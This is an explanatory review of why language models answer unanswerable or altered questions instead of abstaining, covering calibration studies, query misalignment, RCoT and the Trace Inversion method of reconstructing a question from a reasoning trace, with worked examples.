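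The evidence that recognizing a flaw doesn't control the model's answer is mostly correlational. The interruptions show that a model can abstain at a certain moment, and the probes show that its activations differ between the two kinds of problem. Neither method tests whether changing how strongly the model recognizes the flaw changes its final answer. Liu and colleagues' intervention made the models abstain more, but partly by telling them that information might be missing.

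If this explanation is right, the trace should contain useful evidence, though not always in a form that Trace Inversion can use. A trace that keeps mentioning the missing ladder length describes the original question accurately, so a question rebuilt from it might also leave the length out. The two questions would then match, and the detector would accept the answer. If the rebuilt question included the 5 metres that the model had assumed, the mismatch would be clear. A detector that searched for expressions of doubt would flag both traces, but with the lower precision that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

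### Too sure of the answer

A model might also answer because it is overconfident. Researchers often test this by asking it how likely its answer is to be right. The model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 15 points and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

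A low ECE isn't enough to decide when a model should abstain. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four older reasoning models: DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 2.0. The models often reported more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. The study didn't compare them with matched instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show that reasoning training made them overconfident.

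Mei and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it raised accuracy slightly but raised expected calibration error (ECE) much more.

They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, so more reasoning made both models more confident in wrong answers.

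### Evidence that reasoning improves confidence

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on six datasets and reached a more favorable conclusion. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of questions correctly, compared with 64% for its instruction-tuned counterpart. GLM-Z1 still had a lower expected calibration error (0.209 vs. 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643).

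Yoon and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning made the difference. They used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces on TriviaQA, removing passages where the model considered alternatives or backtracked. Accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. They also added three examples of slow reasoning to the prompt of GLM-4, the instruction-tuned counterpart of GLM-Z1, and its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Both results are causal evidence that this style of reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence, at least on trivia questions.

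A third comparison would be even more direct because it runs the same model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. The paper reports much better calibration with reasoning on, but its main results tables give Qwen3 with reasoning the same scores as QwQ, a different model, on every dataset. One set of scores is probably a copying error, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mei and colleagues compared reasoning models with perfect calibration, while Yoon and colleagues compared them with other models, and a model can be overconfident and still be less so than its counterpart. Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models, too, seldom reported confidence below 55%. The type of question also matters. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that reasoning models are often better calibrated on tasks that need reasoning,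 but that results are mixed on factual knowledge.

Newer models only partly fit that pattern. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after solving a problem. Calibration often improved, but on logic problems Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The before and after figures don't measure quite the same thing, however, because confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards concerns whether a particular answer is right (*CALIBER*, 2026).

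Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own success on long, multi-step tasks, and were sometimes worse. Several frontier models grew more overconfident as they went along.

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that its activations contain. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) found that, before a model had written any reasoning, its hidden states nearly separated the problems it could solve from those it could not. This fits better with a failure to use information than with a lack of it. But the finding concerns problems that are too hard for the model, and Peng and colleagues treat difficulty and solvability as independent.

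### Why better confidence may not lead to abstention

The studies by Mei and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues both used questions with correct answers, so neither shows how reasoning affects confidence on unanswerable ones. Better calibration also doesn't guarantee more abstention. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found that both training on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning could improve the calibration of stated confidence on tasks that need reasoning, but reasoning models replied "I don't know" significantly less often on factual questions.

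Training can improve a model's estimate of whether it is right while also teaching it to answer regardless of that estimate. When only correct answers are rewarded, even a perfectly calibrated model gets a higher expected reward from answering at 10% confidence than from abstaining. Poor confidence estimates are therefore the weakest of the three explanations for the drop in abstention after reasoning training, although they may explain some confident wrong answers to hard questions.

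Trace Inversion would also have difficulty detecting overconfidence. A model can confidently give the wrong date while still reasoning about the user's question, so the rebuilt question would match the original. A detector would have to check the reasoning itself for mistakes.

Mei and colleagues tried something similar. They gave the trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how confident it was in the original answer. A neutral request slightly worsened average calibration on the three hardest datasets, while asking the model to look for flaws improved it. The benefit depended on the model. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident after reading its own reasoning.

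## Deciding whether an error comes from a changed question

Gourabathina and colleagues argue that when a model answers but should have abstained, it has answered a different question from the user's, rather than answering the user's question incorrectly. They call this query misalignment, and Trace Inversion is based on the idea.

### The claim

Let q be the user's question. In this account, the model first interprets q as q*, then generates an answer y from p(y | q*), the probability of each answer given that interpretation. The model should abstain if q* is not equivalent to q.

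This would explain why confidence can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Confidence concerns p(y | q*), so a model can be rightly confident in its answer to a different question from the one it was asked. If it assumes that the dog in the prednisone question weighs 20 kg, it can be certain that the dose is 100 mg.

Gourabathina and colleagues apply the idea to five kinds of unanswerable question. The table pairs an example of each with a question the model might answer instead. The substitute questions are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

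| Kind | User's question, q | Possible substitute, q* |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Which country is most likely to host them? |
| Missing context | How much prednisone should this dog have, at 5 mg/kg? | How much should a 20 kg dog have? |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | When did Duke last miss it? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | When did Mark Twain write it? |
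| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | Which inventor do most people consider the most innovative? |

A real example comes from BBQ, a dataset of questions about social stereotypes. A grandson and grandfather were trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give enough information to answer. The method rebuilt the question from the trace of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as one about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable. Someone could answer that version by relying on a stereotype about age.

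### Errors that leave the question unchanged

The claim that an error comes from a changed question almost has to fit when the original question lacks context or its intent is unclear. If a question about a dog's medication omits the dog's weight, any dose in milligrams answers the question for a dog of some weight.

The other three kinds don't require the model to substitute another question. A model may name a host for the 2050 Olympics because it wrongly recalls an announcement. Asked when Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, it may accept the premise and say 1945. In both cases it answers the question as worded, and its mistake is a false belief about the world. Gourabathina and colleagues include treating a false premise as real among the misinterpretations, but a question rebuilt from the Orwell trace would still ask when he wrote the book, so it would match the original.

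The claim that errors come from a changed question is harder still to support when the question is answerable. If the owner says that the dog weighs 12 kg and the model multiplies 5 by 12 and gets 50, it has interpreted the question correctly but miscalculated. Such errors matter because Trace Inversion is meant to catch them too.

The chance of a wrong answer can therefore be split into two parts:

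P(wrong) = P(q* ≠ q) × P(wrong | q* ≠ q) + P(q* = q) × P(wrong | q* = q)

Comparing questions can only catch errors that occur when the model changes the question. Suppose a model changes 10% of the questions and gets 90% of those wrong, and also gets 10% of the unchanged ones wrong. Each group then contributes 9 points to an error rate of 18%, so even a perfect comparison would catch only half of the errors. It would also withhold the 1% of all answers that were right despite the change. In its broadest form, the claim implies that errors on unchanged questions are negligible.

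### What would count against the claim

Almost any wrong number is the right answer to some question, so a defender could always say that the model that got 50 mg had answered a question about a 10 kg dog. If the only evidence for q* is the wrong answer itself, this claim merely redescribes the error, and nothing could refute it.

The claim is testable when something other than the wrong answer identifies q*. If it is true, answers should usually be right when q* matches q, and wrong answers should usually be correct answers to the substitute question.

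The main experiments by Gourabathina and colleagues test whether a mismatch between the original and rebuilt questions is a useful signal for abstaining, not whether errors come from answering a changed question. The signal could be useful even if errors had another source, because a confused trace might yield a poor reconstruction although the model had read the question correctly. Studies that examined the errors themselves, or set up problems where the likely substitute question was known in advance, provide better evidence.

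### RCoT, an early test on arithmetic

Three years before Trace Inversion, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, tried much the same idea on arithmetic problems. The name is short for Reversing Chain-of-Thought. The method looks for changes to the problem and then tries to correct the solution, using the same language model at every step:

1. The model solves the problem step by step.
2. It reconstructs the problem from that solution, following instructions and a few worked examples.
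3. It splits the original and the reconstructed problem into separate lists of conditions.
4. It checks whether each original condition follows from the reconstructed list. If one doesn't, the solution has overlooked or altered it. It then checks each reconstructed condition against the original list, and any that doesn't follow counts as invented.
5. It compares what the two versions ask for.
6. If it finds a difference, a new prompt says that the solution is wrong, lists the differences and asks for a revision. Otherwise the first answer stands.

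In one problem, Mary receives 18 new potted plants and already has 2 on each of her 40 window ledges. She plans to give away 1 from each ledge, and the question is how many will remain. ChatGPT calculated 80 − 40 = 40 and left out the 18 new plants. The reconstructed problem left them out too, which exposed the omission.

In another problem, a mailman delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to each house, with 12 houses in each of 81 blocks. The question is how many pieces he should deliver in each block, and the correct answer is 48. ChatGPT answered 3,888, the total for all 81 blocks, and the question in the reconstructed problem was how many pieces he should deliver in total.

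### How many errors it could find

Xue and colleagues went through 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, sorted the errors by hand and counted how many RCoT had identified.

| Type of error | Number | Found by RCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread what was asked | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as calculation or logic | 55 | 0 |

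The first three rows, which cover changed problems, account for 45 of the 100 errors. RCoT found 26 of those 45 (58%) and none of the other 55. More than half of the wrong answers did not come from a changed problem, which is good evidence against the broad form of the claim, at least for the ChatGPT of 2023. A change can also be hard to detect, as RCoT missed nearly half of the invented conditions. The sample contained only wrong answers, so it can't be used to measure how often RCoT raises false alarms on right ones.

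It is not always clear which row an error belongs in. One problem asks how many shells Martha will have by her tenth birthday if she collects one a month from her fifth. ChatGPT correctly worked out 5 × 12 = 60, then added another 12 and answered 72. Xue and colleagues present this as an invented condition, but it could just as well be a logical slip.

### Comparing conditions or whole problems

RCoT's detailed comparison requires many separate checks. To test whether the checks were necessary, Xue and colleagues removed parts of the comparison and measured ChatGPT's accuracy after revision. SVAMP, like GSM8K, is a set of word problems, and AQuA is a harder multiple-choice set.

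| Method | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step solution, no checking | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
| Full RCoT | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Without comparing what is asked | 80.9% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Without comparing conditions | 80.1% | 53.5% | 78.1% |
| Comparing the whole problems at once | 74.2% | 49.6% | 76.1% |

Comparing whole problems was worse than not checking, partly because it missed small changes. In one problem, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles, and wants to split her eggs into groups of 3. The reconstructed problem grouped all the items. ChatGPT judged the two versions essentially the same when asked to compare them directly, but checking each condition separately revealed the difference.

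The whole-problem comparison must also have flagged some correct solutions, which the model then changed to wrong ones. Missed changes alone couldn't have lowered accuracy below the unchecked level, because the method keeps the first answer when it finds no difference. An abstention method with the same false alarms would withhold correct answers. Trace Inversion also compares whole questions, but it uses newer models and combines three comparisons.

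Detecting errors seems to have been harder than correcting them. When the researchers wrote the feedback and explained what the solution had changed, ChatGPT reached 94.6% accuracy on GSM8K. Part of that gain came from the feedback identifying which answers were wrong, since accuracy was 86.3% without the explanations.

Xue and colleagues also report that the reconstructed problems were closer to the originals on datasets where ChatGPT was more accurate, but the relationship is loose. AQuA and a set of date problems had the lowest similarity and the lowest accuracy. On the other five datasets, similarity stayed between 92 and 94 out of 100 while accuracy ranged from 77% to 90%.

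### Solving the familiar version of a problem

Another way to test the claim is to alter a well-known problem, so that the original is the question a model is most likely to answer by mistake. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, had 17 annotators collect simple puzzles and change a few words so that each needed a completely different solution. This produced 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level.

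In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and travel at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive toward each other and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong in English as well.

The models scored on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 86.5% to 22.7%, and o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%. Long reasoning made little difference to scores on the altered problems, so the habit is not limited to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% with long reasoning and 26.8% without it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23.8% with it and 21.4% without it.

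The models may have treated the changes as typos and answered the question the user seemed to intend. To test this, Yan and colleagues added a prompt guaranteeing that the problems were correct and telling the model to take them literally. The score on altered problems rose to 41.0% for o1 but only to 26.3% for R1, so typo repair explains some of the drop for o1 but little for R1. A model that silently corrects a supposed typo has still answered a different question, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the user meant.

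The models did even worse on the 32 altered text problems that had no solution. Without extra help, no model recognised more than 15% of them as unsolvable; R1 recognised 3.1% and o1 13.8%. With the prompt about literal meaning and a worked example of another unsolvable problem, o1 reached 41.3% and R1 11.3%.

These scores show whether each answer was right, but not whether a wrong answer fitted the original puzzle. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that in *The Riddle Riddle*, for which they altered 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, three days after he arrived, so there is no trick.

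Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. People scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. The models ran without extended reasoning, so the study shows that the problem persists in 2026 models but not how often it occurs when they reason at length.

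### When the question changes

A model's interpretation of a question can change as it reasons, although the formula p(y | q*) suggests that the model settles on one interpretation before answering. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered a puzzle about breeding rabbits so that the rabbits were "permanently infertile", which should keep the population constant. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the familiar solution, in which the population grows as a Fibonacci sequence.

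A language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the altered conditions, to separate misreading a condition from overriding it. Accuracy was then calculated only on the traces that did. On altered AIME problems, 82% of traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B reflected the conditions, compared with 76% for its instruction-tuned counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Among these traces, QwQ answered correctly only 49% of the time and Qwen 59%. On altered problems from MATH500, another mathematics set, the accuracies were 48% and 56%. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so this is only suggestive evidence that reasoning models override conditions more often.

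The drift also shows up within traces. Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of a trace was closer in meaning to the standard solution of the original problem or of the altered one. Accuracy dropped only slightly until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

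Such a trace has no single q*. It first describes the rabbits as infertile but then calculates as if they were fertile, so a model rebuilding the question could reasonably produce either version. Only the version with fertile rabbits would reveal the error.

### Edges that were not in the graph

In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) tested the claim's second prediction almost directly, though that was not their aim. They gave reasoning models graph-coloring problems. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines called edges, and the task is to color the points so that no two joined points share a color. The prompt listed every edge. On graphs with eight points and four colors, most of the models' errors were false claims that a graph was impossible to color.

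An extra edge is an extra constraint, so inventing one can make a solvable problem impossible. The researchers searched the models' traces or explanations for edges that were not in the prompt, then checked whether the wrong answer was correct for the problem with those edges added. It was for 33 of DeepSeek-R1's 39 wrong "impossible" answers when the prompt described a graph, and for 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 when the prompt described friends choosing shirt colors.

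But for Grok 3 Mini at low effort, it was true of only 17 of 143 answers. On the same task, a changed problem can account for nearly all of one model's errors and few of another's.

A trace may not show what caused the answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that depended only on final answers. The models most often invented an edge between the last two points in the list. The researchers built colorable graphs that lacked this edge and would become impossible to color if it were added. Almost every model made more errors on these graphs than on similar ones chosen without this condition, which supports the claim that invented edges cause errors.

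Abstaining whenever the problem has changed would also withhold some correct answers. In the same study, many responses mentioned an invented edge but still reached the right answer, in some cases because the extra edge didn't affect it and in others because the model identified the mistake.

### Errors in newer models

ChatGPT's 45 to 55 split from 2023 may not hold for current models. Most newer studies attribute a smaller share of errors to misreading the problem, though they sort errors differently and use different tasks.

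*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on long logic problems in Chinese at their highest available reasoning settings. Misreading rules or conditions accounted for 12% to 26% of each model's errors, while missing valid cases or including invalid ones accounted for 50% to 64%. A language model classified the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the second kind was more common than the first for all seven models.

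In the October 2026 version of *EngTrace* (2025), calculation slips were the most common error on engineering problems for each of four models, and the majority of errors for three of them. Three experts read 137 wrong answers from the models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models ran at their default settings, which for some meant no extended reasoning. Reasoning might remove some of these slips, since GPT-5.4 mini was among the models whose accuracy rose most when the researchers turned reasoning on.

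Misreading is more prominent in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026). Of the 582 errors in its four main classes, 185 (32%) were failures to understand the problem. These include 53 ignored conditions, 31 invented ones, 27 misinterpreted ones, and 69 misread figures or tables. Another 230 were logical errors, and 135 were calculation errors.

The mix of error types depends heavily on the task. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examined cases where reasoning models that work with images reached the right answer but then changed it. Calculation errors were never the largest cause. Logical errors exceeded 50% for four of the five models on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, while visual errors reached 73.8% for one model on a similar set, MathVision. A misread image changes the problem just as a misread sentence does, but a rebuilt question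 would reveal the misreading only if the trace included the misread details.

These problems have answers, so the error breakdowns are mainly relevant to whether comparing questions can catch ordinary mistakes. For most text problems, a changed question seems to explain a minority of mistakes. The claim that errors come from a changed question has better support on unanswerable mathematics problems, where Liu and colleagues found that models that gave a definite answer had typically made up the missing information.

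Most of the models in *HyperLogic* missed valid cases far more often than they added invalid ones. Unless the trace states a rule that excludes the missed case, there would be no reason to include that rule when rebuilding the question, so the rebuilt question would match the original. One could still say that the model solved a stricter problem than the one it was given, but the claim that errors come from a changed question could then easily be stretched to cover the other errors too.

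## Rebuilding the question from the trace and comparing it with the original

Trace Inversion can be useful even if a changed question explains only some of a model's errors. To catch those errors, the method estimates which question the model answered and compares it with the one the user asked. The procedure that Gourabathina and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. The model receives the user's question, q, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
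2. A language model receives the trace without q and infers the question behind it. This is the reconstructed question, q̂.
3. Three separate checks compare q̂ with q.
4. If at least two of the checks find a mismatch, the system abstains. Otherwise the user gets the answer.

Nobody can observe q*, the question the model really answered, so q̂ is only an estimate of it.

### Writing the trace and rebuilding the question

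Gourabathina and colleagues tested the method on two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and two open non-reasoning models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B, which write out their steps mainly when prompted to. The method therefore needs only some written reasoning, from either kind of model.

The researchers capped each response at 1,024 new tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. In the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, traces on unanswerable questions averaged 1,261 tokens. If a trace is cut off early, the reconstruction relies on the opening steps, which may come before the assumption that changes the question. Applying the method to a current reasoning model would require a higher limit.

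In the second step, the researchers tell a model that it is a puzzle solver and give it the trace. They ask it to work out the initial question from the reasoning steps and tell it not to answer it. The prompt contains no worked examples and no advice about what to include.

The prompt asks for the "initial" question, meaning the one the user first posed, but the method needs the question that the trace answers. If a trace notes that the dog's weight is missing and then assumes 20 kg, a model that is good at inferring the user's question would correctly leave the weight out, which would hide the assumption. Improving this inference could therefore make the method miss more assumptions. The prompt could instead ask for the question that the reasoning would completely answer, including every value it uses, but that wording would need its own test.

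### Comparing sentence embeddings

The first check uses a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns each question into a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Treating the two lists as vectors u and v, the check computes their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

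The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths. For the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1), the numerator is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the denominator is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 0.8. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1. The check finds a mismatch when the similarity is below a chosen threshold, t.

This check is fast, but it compares whole texts, so one changed word in a long question hardly affects the score. It may also miss the end of a long text. According to the model's description, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, the model is meant for sentences and short paragraphs, and by default it cuts off anything beyond 256 word pieces, the units into which it splits text. Several of the nine test datasets have long passages. If a passage comes before the question and fills the limit, the check compares only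 the passages, not the questions.

### Asking a model whether the questions match

For the second check, a language model compares the two questions and outputs "yes" if they convey the same framing, intent and context, or "no" if they don't. Adding or omitting a fact, such as a dog's weight, changes the context, while asking what is likely instead of what happened changes the framing or intent.

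The model can use its knowledge of language and the world here, so it can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. But it has to judge all the details at once. In RCoT, Xue and colleagues compared the questions condition by condition because ChatGPT overlooked small changes when it compared whole problems. Newer models may be better at noticing such changes, but the yes-or-no prompt doesn't make them check the details one by one.

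### Checking for unsupported details

The third check uses Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, a model that IBM trained to judge whether text meets a given criterion. Four of the five researchers behind Trace Inversion also worked on the Granite Guardian models. The criterion here is groundedness, which IBM designed for systems that look up documents before replying. The model flags a reply that the documents contradict or don't support.

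IBM's example concerns *Eat*, a film by Andy Warhol. According to the document, Jonas Mekas, who was born on December 24, 1922, organised the film's first showing on July 16, 1964. The reply to be checked gives Mekas's date of birth as the date of the showing. Granite Guardian outputs "yes", meaning the reply contains an unsupported claim.

The natural way to apply this to two questions is to treat the user's question as the document and the reconstructed question as the reply. The check then counts invented details as unsupported claims but misses omitted ones. For example, if the owner mentions that the dog has already had half of today's dose and the model overlooks this, the reconstructed question would leave it out too, but the original would still support everything that remained. Running the check again with the two questions swapped would expose the omission.

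The second and third checks both use yes-or-no answers, but "yes" means that the questions match in the second check and that something is wrong in the third. Mixing these up in code would reverse one of the three votes without causing any visible error.

IBM warns against using the model outside its prescribed scoring template and notes that it was trained and tested only on English. Comparing two questions can stay within the template, but it is still an unusual use because the model learned to check factual claims, and a question contains few of them. Testing it first on pairs of questions whose differences are known would be sensible.

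### Combining the three votes

Each check casts one vote. Let J be the yes-or-no judgement and G Granite Guardian's output. The system abstains if at least two of these hold:

- cos(u, v) < t
- J = no
- G = yes

Gourabathina and colleagues combine the checks because each did best on a different group of datasets. A majority vote can also cancel out occasional mistakes. If each of the three checks were wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³).

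The real benefit is probably smaller, because all three checks use the same reconstructed question. If the reconstruction leaves out the 20 kg that the model assumed, none of them can find it. If it drops a harmless detail, such as a person's name in a word problem, more than one check may raise a false alarm. Rebuilding the question separately for each check would make their mistakes less alike but require two more model calls.

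### Setting the threshold

The paper's text gives no value for the threshold t. The value used in the experiments may be in the code, which is in an anonymised repository linked from the paper's entry in the ACL Anthology, the conference's online archive. But a new application needs its own threshold, because typical similarities depend on the embedding model, the length of the questions and how closely reconstructions follow the original wording.

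Gourabathina and colleagues describe a way to choose a threshold for the confidence methods they compare against, and it also works for similarity. They run the model on questions set aside from the final test and record which answers are right. They then try every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and keep the one with the fewest errors, counting both right answers withheld and wrong answers given. If the set-aside questions include unanswerable ones, any definite answer to those counts as wrong.

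In an invented example with ten questions, the similarity between the rebuilt and original questions is 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.81 for the five right answers, and 0.93, 0.84, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.52 for the five wrong ones.

| Threshold | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
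| 0.94 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.85 each produce two errors, so the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to give a wrong answer or to withhold a right one. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a withheld right one, the weighted error totals at 0.80, 0.85 and 0.94 are 6, 4 and 3. The 0.94 threshold is then the best of the three, though it withholds three of the five right answers.

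This treats the embedding check as if it worked alone. In the full method, its vote matters only when the other two checks disagree, so the search should count the majority vote's errors at each threshold. That requires more data, because if the other checks disagree on a fifth of 500 held-out questions, only 100 of them help to choose t. The final test then needs new questions, since a threshold tends to perform better on the questions used to choose it.

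### Three worked cases

The first and third cases below are illustrations, with the votes we could expect from the checks. The second comes from Gourabathina and colleagues, who report two of its three votes.

| Case | Embedding similarity | Yes-or-no judgement | Groundedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed weight | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch | Abstain |
| "More likely" | Match | Not reported | Mismatch | Depends on the judgement |
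| Arithmetic slip | Match | Match | Match | Answer |

Kirichenko and colleagues use a question about a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone, in which the owner doesn't give the dog's weight. In the trace, the model assumes a medium-sized dog weighing about 20 kg and multiplies 5 by 20 to get 100 mg. The reconstructed question is how much prednisone to give a 20 kg dog at 5 mg/kg.

The two questions share a topic and most of their content, so their embeddings may well be similar enough to pass. The second check should return "no" because of the added weight, and Granite Guardian should find no support for that weight in the owner's question. With two votes for a mismatch, the system abstains.

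The vote to abstain is close, however. If the judging model regarded the weight as a harmless detail, the system would tell the owner to give 100 mg. Where wrong answers are dangerous, a system could abstain on a single vote, though this would cause more false alarms. The reconstructed question also contains the detail the owner left out, the dog's weight. Trace Inversion uses the reconstructed question only to decide whether to abstain, but a product built on it could then ask what the dog weighs.

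The second case is a question about a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab. The user asked who "was not comfortable using the phone", but gpt-oss-120b reconstructed this as who "is more likely to not be comfortable". The first sentence, 19 of the original's 26 words, is identical in both versions. The embedding check did not flag the change, but Granite Guardian did. Because the two checks disagreed, the system's decision depended on the yes-or-no judgement, which the paper doesn't give for this example.

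This mismatch was visible because the reconstruction explicitly stated the shift to likelihood. Other replies to the same question may contain no such clue. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) studies padding, the filler tokens that software adds to make inputs the same length. It includes this question with three options: the grandfather, the grandson, or that the answer can't be determined. Across nine amounts of padding, Llama 3.1 8B chose the grandfather five times, the grandson once, and "can't be determined" three times.

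Without any padding, the model wrote that the grandson was comfortable, which nothing in the text supports, and concluded that the grandfather was not. A question rebuilt from that reply might include the invented fact, and Granite Guardian could then flag it. But the rebuilt question might also be just "Who was uncomfortable?", which would match the original even though the reply relies on an unfounded assumption.

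In the third case, the model makes an arithmetic error. The owner gives the dog's weight as 12 kg, and the model calculates the dose as 5 × 12 = 50 mg instead of 60 mg. The question rebuilt from this trace asks for the dose for a 12 kg dog at 5 mg/kg, exactly as the owner did. The two questions match on all three checks, so the error goes undetected and the owner gets an answer that is a sixth too low.

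The trace contained the error, "5 × 12 = 50". The model that rebuilt the question could have detected it, but its task was only to produce a question. Recalculating the product would catch the error, but no similarity threshold would, because the cosine similarity is already 1, the highest possible score.

### Rebuilding the question from the answer alone

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, rebuilt questions from the answers of GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, which replied directly, without a reasoning trace. The initial prompt contained several example questions, each followed by its answer. To rebuild a question, the method reversed each pair so that the answer came first, then added the new answer at the end. The model followed the pattern and wrote a question.

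They repeated this five times. Each time, they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random, from 0.6 on the first attempt to 0.92 on the fifth. They then embedded the questions and averaged the similarities:

sim = (1/n) × [cos(e(q), e(q̂₁)) + … + cos(e(q), e(q̂ₙ))]

Here e(q) is the embedding of q, and n is the number of reconstructed questions, which is 5 with one rebuilding model and 15 when all three are used. The method flags the answer as a hallucination if the average is below 0.91. One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, but the printed algorithm is correct.

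Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on three factual tasks, in which models had to name a film's cast from its title and year, give a book's author and year of publication, or name the capitals of 181 countries. The table shows the AUROC scores for the film and book tasks, with all three models doing the rebuilding. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, samples more answers to the same question and checks whether they support the first one.

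| Model and task | Hallucinated answers | InterrogateLLM | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 37% | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3, books | 38% | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama 2 7B, films | 87% | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama 2 7B, books | 66% | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 13B, films | 72% | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama 2 13B, books | 58% | 0.807 | 0.751 |

InterrogateLLM did better in all six comparisons, by 0.025 to 0.056. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that SelfCheckGPT's extra samples often repeated the original mistake and so seemed to confirm it. Working backwards from the answer is a different task, so the model may not make the same mistake.

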